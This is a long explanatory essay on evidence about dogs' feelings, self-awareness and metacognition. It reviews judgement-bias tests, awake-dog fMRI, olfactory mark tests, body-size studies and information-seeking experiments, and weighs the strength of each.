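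A limp is also ambiguous evidence of pain, since a stiff joint shortens a dog's stride even if it doesn't hurt. If the limp eases soon after a painkiller, the dog was probably guarding a sore leg. But many painkillers for lame dogs also reduce swelling, which could loosen the joint whether or not it hurt.

Better evidence would come from dogs that gave something up to get pain relief. A researcher could offer lame and healthy dogs a choice between tasty food and duller food containing a painkiller. If only the lame dogs chose the duller food, and they went back to the tasty food once they had healed, their choice would be hard to explain as a reflex. Browning and Birch report a simpler version with octopuses, in which injured animals preferred a chamber where they had received a painkiller. The dog studies above don't test whether dogs will give something up for relief, because people decide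 when the dogs get the drug and the dogs lose nothing by taking it.

### The judgement-bias test

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. The judgement-bias test uses this tendency to look for bad moods in animals. Harding and colleagues first tried it on rats. The rats learned to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone at another tone to avoid a burst of noise. Rats in unpredictable housing responded to tones between these two as though they expected less food.

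Most studies of dogs use bowls instead of tones:

1. The researcher puts out one bowl at a time. On one side of the room it always contains food, and on the other side it is always empty.
2. Training continues until the dog reliably runs faster to the food side.
3. The researcher then puts an empty bowl somewhere in between, usually at one of three positions: near the food side, in the middle, or near the empty side.
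4. The researcher times the dog's approach. A quick approach counts as "optimistic" and a slow one as "pessimistic".
5. Between these trials, the dog gets more trials at the two original positions, so that it doesn't forget what they mean.

A whippet will beat a bulldog to any bowl, so many researchers adjust for speed:

score = 100 × (time to the in-between bowl − average time to the food side) ÷ (average time to the empty side − average time to the food side)

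Suppose a dog takes 2 seconds to reach the food side, 10 seconds to reach the empty side and 4 seconds to reach the middle. Its score is 100 × (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 25, so it treats the middle more like the food side. A score near 100 would mean that it treats the middle like the empty side.

Michael Mendl and colleagues applied the test to dogs in 2010. Scientific American's *Pessimistic Pooches?*, a critical commentary by Jason Goldman, describes their study of 24 dogs in two British shelters. The researchers left each dog alone in a room for five minutes and added up the time it spent barking, whining, scratching at the door, soiling the floor or destroying things. The totals ranged from 0 to 169 seconds. A day or two later, the dogs with higher totals were slower to reach a bowl midway between the two trained positions. They were no slower to reach the trained positions themselves, so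 they weren't slower in general. The difference near the empty side was not statistically significant, and there was no difference near the food side.

Mendl's team concluded that dogs that react badly to being alone may also be in a worse underlying mood, but added that nobody could know for certain whether the dogs felt that mood. Goldman doubted that their mood was worse at all. Half an hour is hardly long enough for a dog to become attached to a stranger, so the barking may have reflected general anxiety in a stressful place. The slower dogs may also have been less hungry, more distractible or more interested in the people.

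Two later studies partly support Mendl. *Personality traits affecting judgement bias task performance in dogs* (Barnard and colleagues, 2018) tested 31 pet dogs and found that those whose owners reported more separation problems were more pessimistic. But the difference appeared near the food side, where Mendl had found no difference.

Karagiannis, Burman and Mills (2015), in *Dogs with separation-related problems show a “less pessimistic” cognitive bias during treatment*, compared five pet dogs that had separation problems with seven that did not. The five were more pessimistic at first. They then received the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) and a training plan, and after two and six weeks the two groups no longer differed significantly. Fluoxetine can suppress behaviour in general, but that would not easily explain the change, because a dog that was merely subdued should have run more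 slowly. With so few dogs, however, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups had become alike. The study also had no placebo group, so it cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the training.

*Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of dogs. The results below come from that review.

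| What the researchers compared | Dogs | Result at the in-between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who used two or more aversive training methods, and matched owners who did not | 100 | Slower with aversive methods |
| Two weeks of scent games, and two weeks of heelwork | 20 | Faster after scent games |
| Spaniels with and without syringomyelia, a painful disorder of the spinal cord | 21 | Slower with the disorder |
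| Owner present, and owner briefly absent | 24 | No difference |
| Shelter dogs with and without their kennel-mate | 12 | No difference, though separated dogs ran and circled more |
| Dogs with and without new toys | 47 | No difference |
| Dogs with and without epilepsy | 68 | No difference |

The results only loosely match what we would expect if the test tracked mood. The spaniels' results fit well, but painkillers did not remove their pessimism. Dogs with harsher owners were slower, but researchers did not assign the dogs to those owners, so the households may have differed in other ways. The failures are a problem because losing a companion should be one of the likelier causes of a bad mood. *Using judgment bias test in pet and shelter dogs* (Burani et al., 2020) cites an even stranger result, in which a food treat made dogs more pessimistic. One explanation is that they were less hungry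 afterwards.

Results on the test also depend on things other than mood. Gazzano and colleagues describe a study of 16 laboratory Labradors in which how quickly a dog learned a separate memory task accounted for 56% of the variation in approach times near the food side. Another team tested 15 dogs five times without doing anything to change their mood. The dogs got steadily slower, probably because they learned that the in-between bowls were always empty. Individual dogs were also so inconsistent that one that seemed optimistic in one session could easily seem pessimistic in the next. The test is therefore a poor guide to an individual dog's mood.

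### The smell of a stressed person

Only two of the 15 experiments in the review kept both the people handling the dogs and the people scoring them unaware of the treatment. One tested the hormone oxytocin. The other, *The odour of an unfamiliar stressed or relaxed person affects dogs’ responses* (Parr-Cortes, Müller and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the smell of human stress would put dogs in a worse mood.

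Eleven volunteers first gave a speech to two stern researchers and then counted down aloud from 1,022 in thirteens, starting again after every mistake. In another session, they watched videos of forests and the sea. Cloths under their arms collected sweat, and they breathed on the cloths afterwards. The researchers kept the cloths of the three people with the clearest stress response.

Eighteen pet dogs took the bowl test three times, about a week apart. The first session used a clean cloth. In the next two, half the dogs smelled the stressed odor first and the other half smelled the relaxed odor first. The handler opened a jar containing the cloth for 20 seconds before each test run. To check that the dogs weren't finding the food by smell, the researchers put food in the bowl on the usually empty side at the end. The dogs did not approach it any faster.

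With the stressed smell, dogs were about half as likely at any given moment to reach a bowl near the empty side as with the clean cloth. The stressed smell had no effect for bowls in the middle or near the food side. When the researchers grouped the dogs by the order of the smells, only those given the stressed smell in the last session showed the effect. Most importantly, the dogs' responses to the stressed and relaxed smells did not differ significantly.

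The smell of a stranger's fear may have lowered the dogs' mood, but a simpler explanation is that they had learned by the third session that bowls near the empty side never held food. The clean cloth always came first, so the dogs had more practice by the time they smelled the stranger. They were certainly still learning, because they also grew slower to approach the empty side and faster to approach the food side. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.027) and would not pass a standard correction for testing three positions, which requires about 0.017. Parr-Cortes and colleagues recommend adding a group that smells only clean cloths in every session, which would show how much of the change comes from practice.

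Even a reliable judgement-bias test would not settle whether a dog feels the mood. Browning and Birch report that honeybees become pessimistic after someone shakes them, and many people who are sure that dogs feel are unsure about bees. Someone who accepts the test as proof of feeling in dogs has to accept it in bees too, or explain what else about dogs makes the difference.

### Scanning awake dogs

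An MRI scan requires the subject to lie still in a narrow, noisy tube. *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs* (Berns, Brooks and Spivak, 2012) describes scanning two pet dogs, Callie and McKenzie, without drugs or straps. The dogs learned through rewards to rest their chins on a support, and they could leave at any time.

Once the dog was still, its handler gave one of two signals. A raised left hand meant a piece of hot dog was coming, and two hands pointing towards each other meant no food. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. In both dogs, the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn about rewards, responded more to the hot-dog signal.

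*Replicability and Heterogeneity of Awake Unrestrained Canine fMRI Responses* (Berns, Brooks and Spivak, 2013) extended the experiment to 13 dogs, including the first two. Eight showed a stronger caudate response to the food signal. The group result was statistically significant after the researchers excluded Caylin, a border collie whose caudate responded strongly in the opposite direction. They suggested that a raised hand may have meant "stay" to her, because her handler used hand signals in agility competitions. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing her result.

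*One pair of hands is not like another* (Cook, Spivak and Berns, 2014) replicated the finding, with all 13 dogs responding more to the food signal than to the other signal. The signals came from the dog's handler, a stranger or a picture on a screen, and how much the source affected a dog's response was related to the dog's aggression score on a personality questionnaire.

The response in these scans comes when the dog sees the signal, before it gets any food. Dogs move their heads when they eat, so the researchers usually discarded the scans from the moment when the dog would have been enjoying its hot dog. The scans therefore don't necessarily show a happy dog, even though people's brains respond in a similar way. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 11 of 17 people showed a positive caudate response to a cue that fruit juice was coming.

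Berns and colleagues interpret the activity as a prediction of reward and suggest that it might also measure motivation. Neither is the same as pleasure. A smoker can crave a cigarette without expecting to enjoy it, and a brain can learn that a signal predicts food without any accompanying feeling. The scans are good evidence that dogs and people use similar parts of the brain to anticipate rewards. They would be evidence of felt pleasure only if researchers had separate reasons to think this activity is pleasant for dogs.

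### How much doubt is left

In 2012 a group of neuroscientists issued the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. Browning and Birch report that the signatories held, on neurological grounds, that all mammals and birds, and many other animals including octopuses, have brains or nervous systems complex enough to support conscious experience. Their claim was about sentience in the broad sense.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published in April 2024, relied more on behaviour. It reported strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects. Neither declaration added new evidence about dogs, but both indicate how little disagreement remains about mammals.

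A sceptic can accept all the evidence so far and still ask why dogs must feel anything. DeGrazia concedes that an animal with complex enough unconscious processing could, in principle, meet all six of his criteria and feel nothing. That possibility is more plausible if, as Dawkins argues, some human emotion is unconscious. This is the sceptic's strongest objection, and more bowl tests won't answer it, because researchers still can't tell felt emotions from unfelt ones in animals.

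But people face a version of the same problem with each other. DeGrazia argues that we know other people have minds because this best explains their behaviour, given that they belong to our species and have brains like ours. Dogs are not human, but much of the rest of the argument applies to them. A sceptic who denies that an injured dog feels pain must suppose that a system very like the one that makes pain unpleasant in people has a similar function in dogs but produces no unpleasant feeling. That is possible, but nobody has given a good reason to believe it.

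For crabs and insects, unlike dogs, the burden of proof is on those who say the animals feel, because their nervous systems are so different from ours. Some critics argue that an animal cannot feel pain without a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with conscious experience in people. Their opponents reply that other kinds of brain might produce pain in other ways. The dispute is hard to settle, but it doesn't affect dogs, which have a neocortex.

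Browning and Birch report that researchers have not conclusively found nociceptors in crabs and their relatives. The behavioural evidence is also weaker for crustaceans and insects than for dogs. Some crabs and shrimps rub or tend their wounds, though one team failed to repeat this result. Some insects go on feeding and mating when severely injured, whereas a dog with a broken leg usually holds it off the ground. Injured bees in one experiment did not choose to take morphine, but this may be weak evidence about whether they were in pain, since nobody knows whether morphine relieves pain in bees.

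## Do dogs recognise themselves and know their own bodies?

An animal could be in pain without being aware of itself as the one in pain, so evidence that dogs feel does not show that they are self-aware. Dogs fail the best-known test of self-awareness, which uses a mirror. They do better on tests that use smell and on problems in which their own body gets in the way. Researchers disagree about how much self-awareness a dog needs to pass these tests.

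### The mark test

In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then secretly put odourless red dye on their brows. When they next saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own faces. Chimpanzees with only a sham mark did not. Children start to pass this mirror test between 18 months and two years old. Gallup regards a pass as evidence of self-awareness, which he defines in the Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight* as "the ability to become the object of your own attention".

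Researchers have also reported passes by dolphins, an elephant and a magpie. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Self-Aware Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018), Gallup accepts only passes by chimpanzees, orangutans and humans. Researchers also disagree about what a pass means. *Through the looking glass*, a paper on dolphins and mirrors, mentions the proposal that it may show only kinaesthetic matching, in which an animal matches the movements it sees with those it feels itself making. A chimpanzee could learn in this way that the body in the mirror is the one it is moving, without thinking of itself as an individual with a past.

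Dogs that are new to mirrors often treat their reflection as another dog, and most eventually ignore it. But some learn to use a mirror to find hidden food or see what is behind them, as Scientific American's *Do Dogs Know Themselves?* points out. Dogs can evidently learn something about reflections without taking an interest in their own.

A dog could recognise its reflection and still fail the mirror test, because it also has to notice the mark, care about it and respond in a way that an observer can record. Dogs groom themselves less than apes do, and a dog with mud on its forehead seldom seems troubled by it. The dye is odourless so that the animal can find the mark only with the mirror, but this also prevents dogs from using smell, the sense they rely on most.

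*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, a review of this research, warns that an animal may fail the test because the mark means nothing to it. A meaningful mark doesn't always help, though. Marmosets marked with chocolate, which they love, tried to eat it off the mirror. A dog's failure is weak evidence that it lacks self-awareness, since a self-aware dog might well fail too.

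### Urine in place of a mirror

Over five winters, the biologist Marc Bekoff tested his dog, Jethro, by moving urine-soaked snow along a path near Boulder, Colorado (Bekoff, 2001, *Observations of Scent-Marking and Discriminating Self from Others by a Domestic Dog*). He scooped up each clump in clean gloves while Jethro was elsewhere, and patted it into fresh snow further along. When Jethro arrived within ten seconds, 90% of his sniffs at his own urine lasted less than three seconds, compared with 19% for other males' urine and 16% for females'. He urinated on 21% of the clumps containing his own urine and 87% of those containing other males'.

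Jethro clearly told his own urine from that of other dogs, but he may simply have found a familiar smell dull. When he arrived later, he sniffed his own urine for longer, and the share of short sniffs fell to 54% and then 44%, as we would expect if a smell is most boring when a dog has just encountered it. But even after two to five minutes, he paid more attention to other dogs' urine. Bekoff knew whose urine was whose while he timed the sniffs, and he recommended that future observers not know. Scientific American quotes his conclusion that Jethro had a sense of "mine-ness" but not necessarily of "I-ness".

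Another biologist, Roberto Cazzolla Gatti, gave four dogs that had known one another for years a choice of five containers, four each holding one dog's urine and one blank. Each dog spent much less time on its own urine than on the others'. In Science News Explores' *Do dogs have a sense of self?*, Gatti makes the bolder argument that a dog that recognises a smell as "mine" understands what is "mine", and is therefore self-aware. He also found that sniffing times varied with age and took this as a sign that self-recognition develops as dogs get older, though four dogs are far too few to establish that.

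Gatti's argument depends on the dog thinking of the smell as "mine" rather than as "the usual one". Some reptiles also distinguish their own smell from that of others. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* describes male garter snakes that responded differently to their own scent than to that of littermates on the same diet, and Szabo and Ringler (2023), in *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals*, report a similar ability in geckos. If this is enough for self-awareness, these reptiles have it too. It seems more likely that an animal can do this without any concept of itself.

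### The olfactory mirror

Neither Bekoff nor Gatti changed the dog's smell, so their tests had no equivalent of the red mark. Horowitz added one in *Smelling themselves* (2017). She recruited 36 pet dogs that had taken scent-work classes, because other dogs did not reliably approach the containers. The recruited dogs' owners collected the urine.

In each trial, the experimenter put three small tins with air holes on the floor, two and a half metres from the dog. The middle tin held water, and the outer two held the two smells being compared. The dog had 30 seconds to investigate, and Horowitz counted it as sniffing a tin whenever its nose was within ten centimetres of that tin. The experimenter turned her back, and neither she nor the owner knew what was in the tins. To stop owners from giving cues, Horowitz asked them to count how often the dog looked back at them. She scored the videos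 without knowing which tin was which.

The "mark" was a sliver of spleen from a dog that had died with cancer. Horowitz chose it because she expected dogs to notice diseased tissue. The 35 dogs with usable data sniffed their own urine for longer when it contained the tissue, but they sniffed the tissue alone for about as long as the mixture, so they might have been interested in the tissue rather than in any change to their own smell.

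Horowitz needed a less interesting mark to tell these explanations apart, so she ran a second experiment using cotton scented with anise oil. She tested 12 dogs and got data from 11. This time the dogs sniffed the mixture of their urine and anise for longer than either their plain urine or the anise alone. The table gives the results and, where Horowitz reports it, the size of the difference in standard deviations.

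| Comparison | Tissue experiment | Anise experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Own urine with mark, and own urine alone | Longer with mark (0.90) | Longer with mark (0.58) |
| Own urine with mark, and mark alone | No significant difference (0.32) | Longer with urine (1.15) |
| Own urine, and mark alone | Not tested | No significant difference (8 dogs) |
| Own urine, and a strange dog's | Longer for the stranger's | Not tested |
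| Own urine, and a housemate's | No significant difference (13 dogs) | Not tested |

Sniffing times varied widely. In the tissue experiment, one of the most extreme dogs sniffed its marked urine for 18 seconds and its plain urine for 4. Another sniffed its own urine for less than 4 seconds and the stranger's for 43, staying at the tin after time was up.

The anise result makes it unlikely that the dogs were interested only in the added smell. But in *That dog won't fit*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2019) object that dogs may spend longer on any smell that is new or more complex, and urine with anise is more complex than urine or anise alone. The statistical evidence is also thin. The two differences in the anise experiment have p-values of 0.043 and 0.018, and neither would pass a standard correction for three comparisons.

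Horowitz suggests adding anise to a housemate's urine as a follow-up test. If dogs were as interested in that mixture as in their own urine with anise, their interest would have nothing to do with the urine being their own. There is some reason to expect this result, since the dogs in her study found a housemate's plain urine no more interesting than their own.

### Should the dogs have sniffed themselves?

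Gallup and his colleague James Anderson published a critique in 2018. They too wanted a comparison with other familiar smells, such as a companion dog's or the owner's. They also objected that dogs that recognised their own altered smell "should have attempted to smell themselves", as a chimpanzee at a mirror touches its own face and not the glass, but Horowitz did not report any dogs smelling themselves.

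Horowitz had already argued that no mark test requires an animal to remove the mark, only to investigate it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the chimpanzee investigates its own body while the dog investigates a tin. Horowitz told the Star-Advertiser that her test and the mirror test are not precisely parallel, because a dog can't use a smell to restore its appearance. In her view, the animal in both tests selectively investigates something that comes from itself but has changed.

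In *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*, Cazzolla Gatti replies that his 2016 paper had already met both demands. His dogs had lived with one another's smells for years, and when he released them together after the test, he saw them "sometimes stopping to sniff themselves". But he had not added anything to their urine, so they had no change to look for on their bodies. They were also sniffing each other at the time, and he admitted the behaviour was hard to interpret.

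Gallup and Anderson are right that Horowitz's experiment does not show self-recognition, but they may expect too much of the dogs, because a dog could recognise its urine as its own and still not sniff itself. A reflection moves with the body and shows its present state, whereas urine is more like a signature. Someone who finds that a stranger has altered their signature will look closely at the paper, but has no reason to look at their own hand.

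### Stepping off the mat

A young toddler who is asked to hand over the blanket they are sitting on will usually stay put and eventually give up. Children begin to solve this problem at about 18 to 24 months, roughly when they pass the mark test. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, gave a version of the blanket task to 32 dogs. Each dog sat on a small mat with a toy tied to the edge, and its owner told it to pass over the toy. The dog could lift the toy only by getting off the mat.

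A dog might leave the mat out of frustration with a toy that won't move. As a control, the researchers tied the toy to a hook in the ground at the edge of the mat. The two setups looked the same to the dog, but getting off the mat would not free a toy tied to the ground. In the first trial of each kind, 27 of the 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, and 14 left when the toy was attached to the ground. With the toy attached to the mat, the dogs also left sooner and more often kept it in their mouths, which suggests that they were still trying to deliver it.

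Pulling on the toy also moved the mat under the dog's paws, which might have startled the dog into leaving. The researchers checked this beforehand by tugging the mat with a rope while the dog sat on it with nothing to fetch. Only 5 of 49 dogs got off, and the researchers excluded them from the rest of the study.

A weakness of the ground control is that the toy on the hook could move only about five centimetres, so a dog that kept hold of it could not back away very far. Lenkei and colleagues reply that the dog's hind feet could still leave the mat, and across all four trials, dogs did take their hind feet off sooner when the toy was attached to the mat. But the difference was not significant in the first trials alone, which are the most informative because the dogs had not yet had a chance to learn what worked.

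The simplest explanation is that a dog backs away when its own pulling disturbs the surface under its feet. Even then, the dog would have to respond differently to movement it causes and movement someone else causes, because the same dogs had stayed on the mat when the experimenter tugged it. The dog may instead represent its body as an object and understand that this object is in the way, which is the richest explanation. The study makes this plausible but does not establish it. It also tested unusually capable dogs, all of which could already hand over an unfamiliar object on command.

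### Gaps, doors and detours

A dog may know that its body can be in the way without knowing how big its body is. A dog that picks the larger of two doors may just find large doors more comfortable, so Lenkei and colleagues presented one opening at a time in their 2019 experiments. In the first experiment, 32 dogs approached a large opening faster than one that was too small, and their speed towards a medium opening was in between. By then, the dogs had already had ten trials in which they could have learned which openings they could get through.

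In the second experiment, the researchers shrank the opening for each of 42 dogs until the dog failed to go through, then enlarged it by one step. Nineteen dogs did not try the opening that was too small, but only six refused the enlarged one. The dogs took longer to reach the small opening than the last one they had passed through. But they did not take significantly longer to set off, so there is no sign that they judged the gap from the starting point. They were about as slow to reach the enlarged opening as the small one, perhaps because their last attempt had gone badly.

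The third experiment compared 18 short-legged dogs with 17 long-legged dogs. After three trips through a tall, narrow opening, the dogs faced an opening of the same size turned on its side. A vizsla had to crouch much lower than a dachshund to get through, so if dogs know how tall they are, the long-legged ones should have slowed down more. The researchers found no difference in how much the two groups slowed down. They suggested that the change had surprised both groups, and acknowledged that nobody knows whether a dachshund's idea of its own size reflects its short legs.

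In *Can Dogs Limbo?*, Horowitz, West and colleagues (2021) lowered a panel over an opening and watched how 43 dogs got under it. The dogs took an average of 1.2 seconds to reach the opening on the first trial and 5.8 seconds on their last successful trial. Short and tall dogs both first adjusted their posture, usually by ducking their heads, when the opening was 91% of their shoulder height. This match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers lowered the panel in steps scaled to each dog's size, so any dog that first ducked on the fourth trial would have done so at about 90% of its height. Many dogs also tried to squeeze through gaps that were too small for them, though they had little to lose by trying, since there was a treat on the other side.

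Thirteen of these dogs took part in a second study, in which they had to carry sticks through a gap 61 centimetres wide, but only six gave usable data. Those six hit the sides most often with the longest stick, and turned their heads only after a collision. When the researchers let them choose a stick at the end, three took the longest. The dogs showed no sign of knowing in advance that the stick had made them wider, though six dogs are too few to settle the question.

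In everyday life, dogs can often go round an obstacle instead of through it. In *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle*, Pongrácz, Dobos and colleagues (2023) put food behind a transparent fence and gave 68 dogs a choice between a seven-metre detour and a two-metre shortcut through a door. Most dogs took the shortcut when the door was 68 centimetres square and the detour when it was 21. They made these choices the first time they saw the door open. Dogs with three practice detours were no more likely to keep detouring than dogs with one. Dogs with shorter heads went to the door more often, possibly because they see less well to the side.

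All of these dogs stood between 50 and 67 centimetres at the shoulder, so none could fit through the small door. A dog could have solved the problem by avoiding very small holes, without comparing the hole with its own body. A better test would use a door that some dogs could fit through and others could not.

Dobos and Pongrácz (2025), in *Body Awareness Does Not Need a Pedigree*, came closer by matching the door to the dog. They tested 45 mixed-breed dogs and made the small door 11 to 20 centimetres lower than each dog's shoulder, which still let the dog squeeze through. Dogs took longer to reach the food with the small door, but door size had no significant effect on which route they chose. About half of the small-door group detoured when the door first opened, and more used the door later. The researchers interpret the slower times as evidence of body awareness, but ducking through a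 low door or taking a detour takes longer anyway.

One group had also watched a person walk round the fence three times. The demonstrations had no significant overall effect on the dogs' route, although dogs that had watched the last one longest were more likely to detour on the next trial.

In *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception* (January 2026), Starić, Arnauer and colleagues returned to offering two openings at once. They argued that with only one, a dog's speed may reflect how much it wants to reach the other side. They tested 49 dogs, 25 of them trained in agility, a sport in which dogs race through tunnels and over jumps. The owner wore a blindfold and the experimenter stayed outside the room.

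When one opening was too small and the other just big enough, the dogs tried the passable one first 97% of the time if the openings were wide and low, and 81% of the time if they were tall and narrow. When both openings were passable, the dogs tried each one first about equally often, although they eventually walked through the larger one more often. A dog that merely preferred larger openings should have tried the larger one first more often, so this is some of the best evidence that dogs take their own size into account.

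Dogs seem to make this judgement only at close range. In five of the six size comparisons, their first approach was no better than chance. Agility training did not significantly affect which size they chose, though trained dogs were generally quicker to get through. When the openings differed in shape, dogs avoided the circular ones, which the researchers had expected them to prefer. Several dogs also hit their backs on the top of the low openings. Starić and colleagues credit agility dogs with better shape perception, but these dogs did not differ significantly from untrained dogs in the direct comparison, and they preferred the low openings, which the researchers had expected them to avoid.

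### A self made of parts

Lenkei and colleagues propose that self-representation consists of several connected skills, which evolved according to each species' needs. These "building blocks" include recognising oneself through different senses, understanding how one's body relates to its surroundings, and remembering one's own actions. A species can have some of these skills and lack others. Starić and colleagues divide the bodily part into knowing that one's body is an object, knowing its properties (such as size), and relating those properties to other things. They tested the last of these by covering openings with plastic plants, paper or wood. They report that dogs showed some understanding of which materials would give way.

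This proposal explains how dogs can pass the mat test and fail the mirror test, although children begin to pass both at about the same age. It also means that researchers don't have to treat one test as the measure of a self. The table applies the proposal to dogs.

| Skill | Evidence in dogs | Simplest explanation | Richest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling their own odour from strangers' | Strong | Familiar smells are dull | The dog knows that the smell is its own |
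| Noticing a change in their own odour | Suggestive | Mixed smells are more interesting | The dog knows that its own smell has changed |
| Recognising their reflection | None | The dog doesn't know whose reflection it is | The dog knows but ignores the mark |
| Treating their body as an obstacle | Fairly good, from one study | The dog backs off when its pulling moves the mat | The dog understands that its body is in the way |
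| Judging gaps by their own size | Good at close range | The dog has learned how passable gaps look from its own height | The dog compares the gap with a mental image of its body |
| Judging what they can push through | Some, from one study | Similar materials have given way before | The dog weighs its own strength against the material |

Calling these skills parts of a self is difficult because an animal might have several of them without having a concept of itself. Pongrácz and colleagues cite experiments in which budgerigars changed how they flew when a gap was close to their wingspan, and bumblebees adjusted their flight to their own size. Similarly, people turn their shoulders to get through a doorway narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, and can do so while thinking about something else. Their brains use information about their bodies without requiring them to think about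 themselves.

These skills would be better evidence of a self if dogs could combine them. A researcher could, for example, fit a dog with a bulky harness, let it learn its new width by brushing against furniture, and then have it choose between gaps by sight. If it chose correctly the first time, it would probably be using one representation of its body for both tasks. That would still only show that the dog knows its body in the present. Selfhood also requires awareness of existing over time, which would have to be shown by other evidence, such as whether dogs remember what they have done.

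## Do dogs know what they know and remember what they did?

A dog that can judge whether its body will fit through a gap may know nothing about its own mind or past. Psychologists have studied dogs' metacognition, their sensitivity to what they do or do not know, by testing whether dogs look for information they lack. They have also tested whether dogs remember particular events, including their own actions. Dogs have had some success in both kinds of test, but in the tests so far they could have succeeded without thinking about themselves.

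### Checking before choosing

In 2001 the psychologists Call and Carpenter tested whether apes and young children check when they are unsure, as a traveller does when she opens her bag to see if she packed her passport. An experimenter hid a reward in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one, and they looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues report in *Information Seeking in Animals* that five of the six apes in the first experiment looked on the first trial in which they needed to, before the test could have taught them that looking helped. Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020) point out another advantage of this method in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* The experimenter controls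 what the animal has seen and so knows whether it has the information.

Dogs did badly in an early test of whether they know what they know. In *Visual perspective taking in dogs (Canis familiaris) in the presence of barriers*, Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2004) tested ten dogs with two boxes. Each box had a transparent window with small holes on one side, through which a dog could look or sniff, and a lever on the other side for choosing that box. When the dogs had seen where the food went, they chose correctly about 90% of the time. When they had not, they rarely checked the windows and did no better than chance.

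McMahon, Macpherson and Roberts got a similar result in 2010. They taught six dogs that food was always under whichever of four boxes had a white side, then rotated the boxes. When the rotation was 90 degrees or more, the dogs chose no better than chance, and none walked round to look for the white side. The researchers then led the dogs on a leash to a spot where they could see it. The dogs chose well from there, but went back to guessing when they started from the old position again.

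The same team had more success when the information came from a person. Seven dogs had to approach one of two people before choosing among three boxes. One person then pointed to the food, while the other stood with her back turned. The dogs approached the helpful person 65% of the time. They found the food on 73% of those trials, compared with 36% when they chose the other person. They might have preferred the helpful person only because choosing her brought more food, so the researchers tested seven new dogs and made the rewards equal whichever person the dogs chose. These dogs still approached the helpful person 63% of the time.

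The dogs' choice is weak evidence that they knew they were ignorant. Roberts and colleagues suggest that animals may simply be drawn to anything that predicts where food is. In their own experiment, rats chose the side of a maze with useful signs on 89% of test trials, although both sides gave equal rewards. Yet rats in another maze never reared up to look over a barrier that hid the sign they needed. The dogs' choice would be stronger evidence if they lost interest in the helpful person once they had seen where the food was.

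### The two fences

Training may have hidden the dogs' ability in the earlier tests, because a dog that has learned to press a lever for food may press it automatically. Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, therefore used a more natural task. They put two V-shaped fences in a room, with the points facing the dog. An experimenter placed a reward behind one fence through a narrow gap at the point. The dog had to walk round the fence to get the reward, but it could look or sniff through the gap first.

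Forty-eight dogs each had 24 trials in which they saw where the reward went and 24 in which a curtain blocked their view. Half the dogs were looking for food and half for their favourite toy. They checked the gaps more often when they had not seen, as apes and children do. But checking did not help them much:

- They chose the correct fence 94% of the time when they had seen the reward go in, and 57% when they had not.
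- When they had not seen but did check, they were right 68% of the time.
- Only eight of the 48 dogs individually beat chance on the trials with the curtain.

A second group of 24 dogs also checked more often when they had not seen where the reward was hidden, but they chose correctly on only 52% of those trials, no better than chance. Apes that started checking the tubes kept doing so, whereas the first group of dogs checked less in their second session. The dogs checked the empty side and then went straight to the other one in about 5% of cases, compared with about 20% for primates in similar tests. Bräuer (2021), in *Perspectives on Dog–Human Interactions*, concludes that dogs seek information when they are uncertain, but less flexibly than great apes or children.

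### Doubt or a default?

A dog could check more often when it has not seen where the food went, even if it does not know that it is ignorant. A hungry dog may search by default. If it sees food go behind the left fence, it has a strong impulse to run left, which overrides the search. If a closed curtain hides where the food goes, the dog has no such impulse, so it sniffs around. Psychologists call this explanation "response competition."

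The way Belger and Bräuer selected their dogs makes this explanation more plausible. To enter the experiment, a dog had to fetch a reward without checking the gap, either four times in a row or in four out of six tries. On all of these trials, the dogs saw where the reward went. They had therefore practised going straight to a reward when they had seen where it went, but not when they hadn't.

Changing the value of the reward can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a dog sees the experimenter put a piece of sausage behind the left fence. If the dog follows its strongest impulse, it should check less often than it would for dry food, because the sausage attracts it more. If it knows that it could be wrong, it should check more often, because it has more to lose. The apes in a 2010 study by Call checked more for better food, even when they had seen where it was. *Dogs Know When They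 Don’t Know*, a press release about the fence study from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, compares this "passport effect" to the way people check more carefully for a passport than for something less important.

The dogs did neither. The second group ran faster to sausage than to dry food, so they evidently knew which was there, but they checked equally often for both. In the first group, dogs looking for food were faster than dogs looking for a toy and tended to check less, as response competition predicts. However, the difference in checking was not quite statistically significant, and it may have had other causes, such as the toy's size.

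Even if dogs did check more often for sausage, they might not be thinking about what they know. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed that an animal may look around just because it feels anxious. More valuable food would make it more anxious. A passport effect would therefore be evidence against response competition, but it would not establish metacognition.

Belger and Bräuer also made 25 dogs wait before they could fetch food they had seen the experimenter hide. The dogs checked on 28% of trials after five seconds and 35% after two minutes, which was not a significant increase. Their accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%, so they had little reason to check more, but Call's apes, which were about as accurate, checked more after a long wait, mostly in the tube that held the food. Even if the dogs had checked more, the result would have been hard to interpret, because forgetting where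 the food is would weaken both a dog's confidence and its impulse to run there.

The press release's title overstates the study's findings, and according to its text, the results do not settle whether dogs have metacognition. Dogs adjust their search to what they have seen, but nobody has shown that they know why they are searching.

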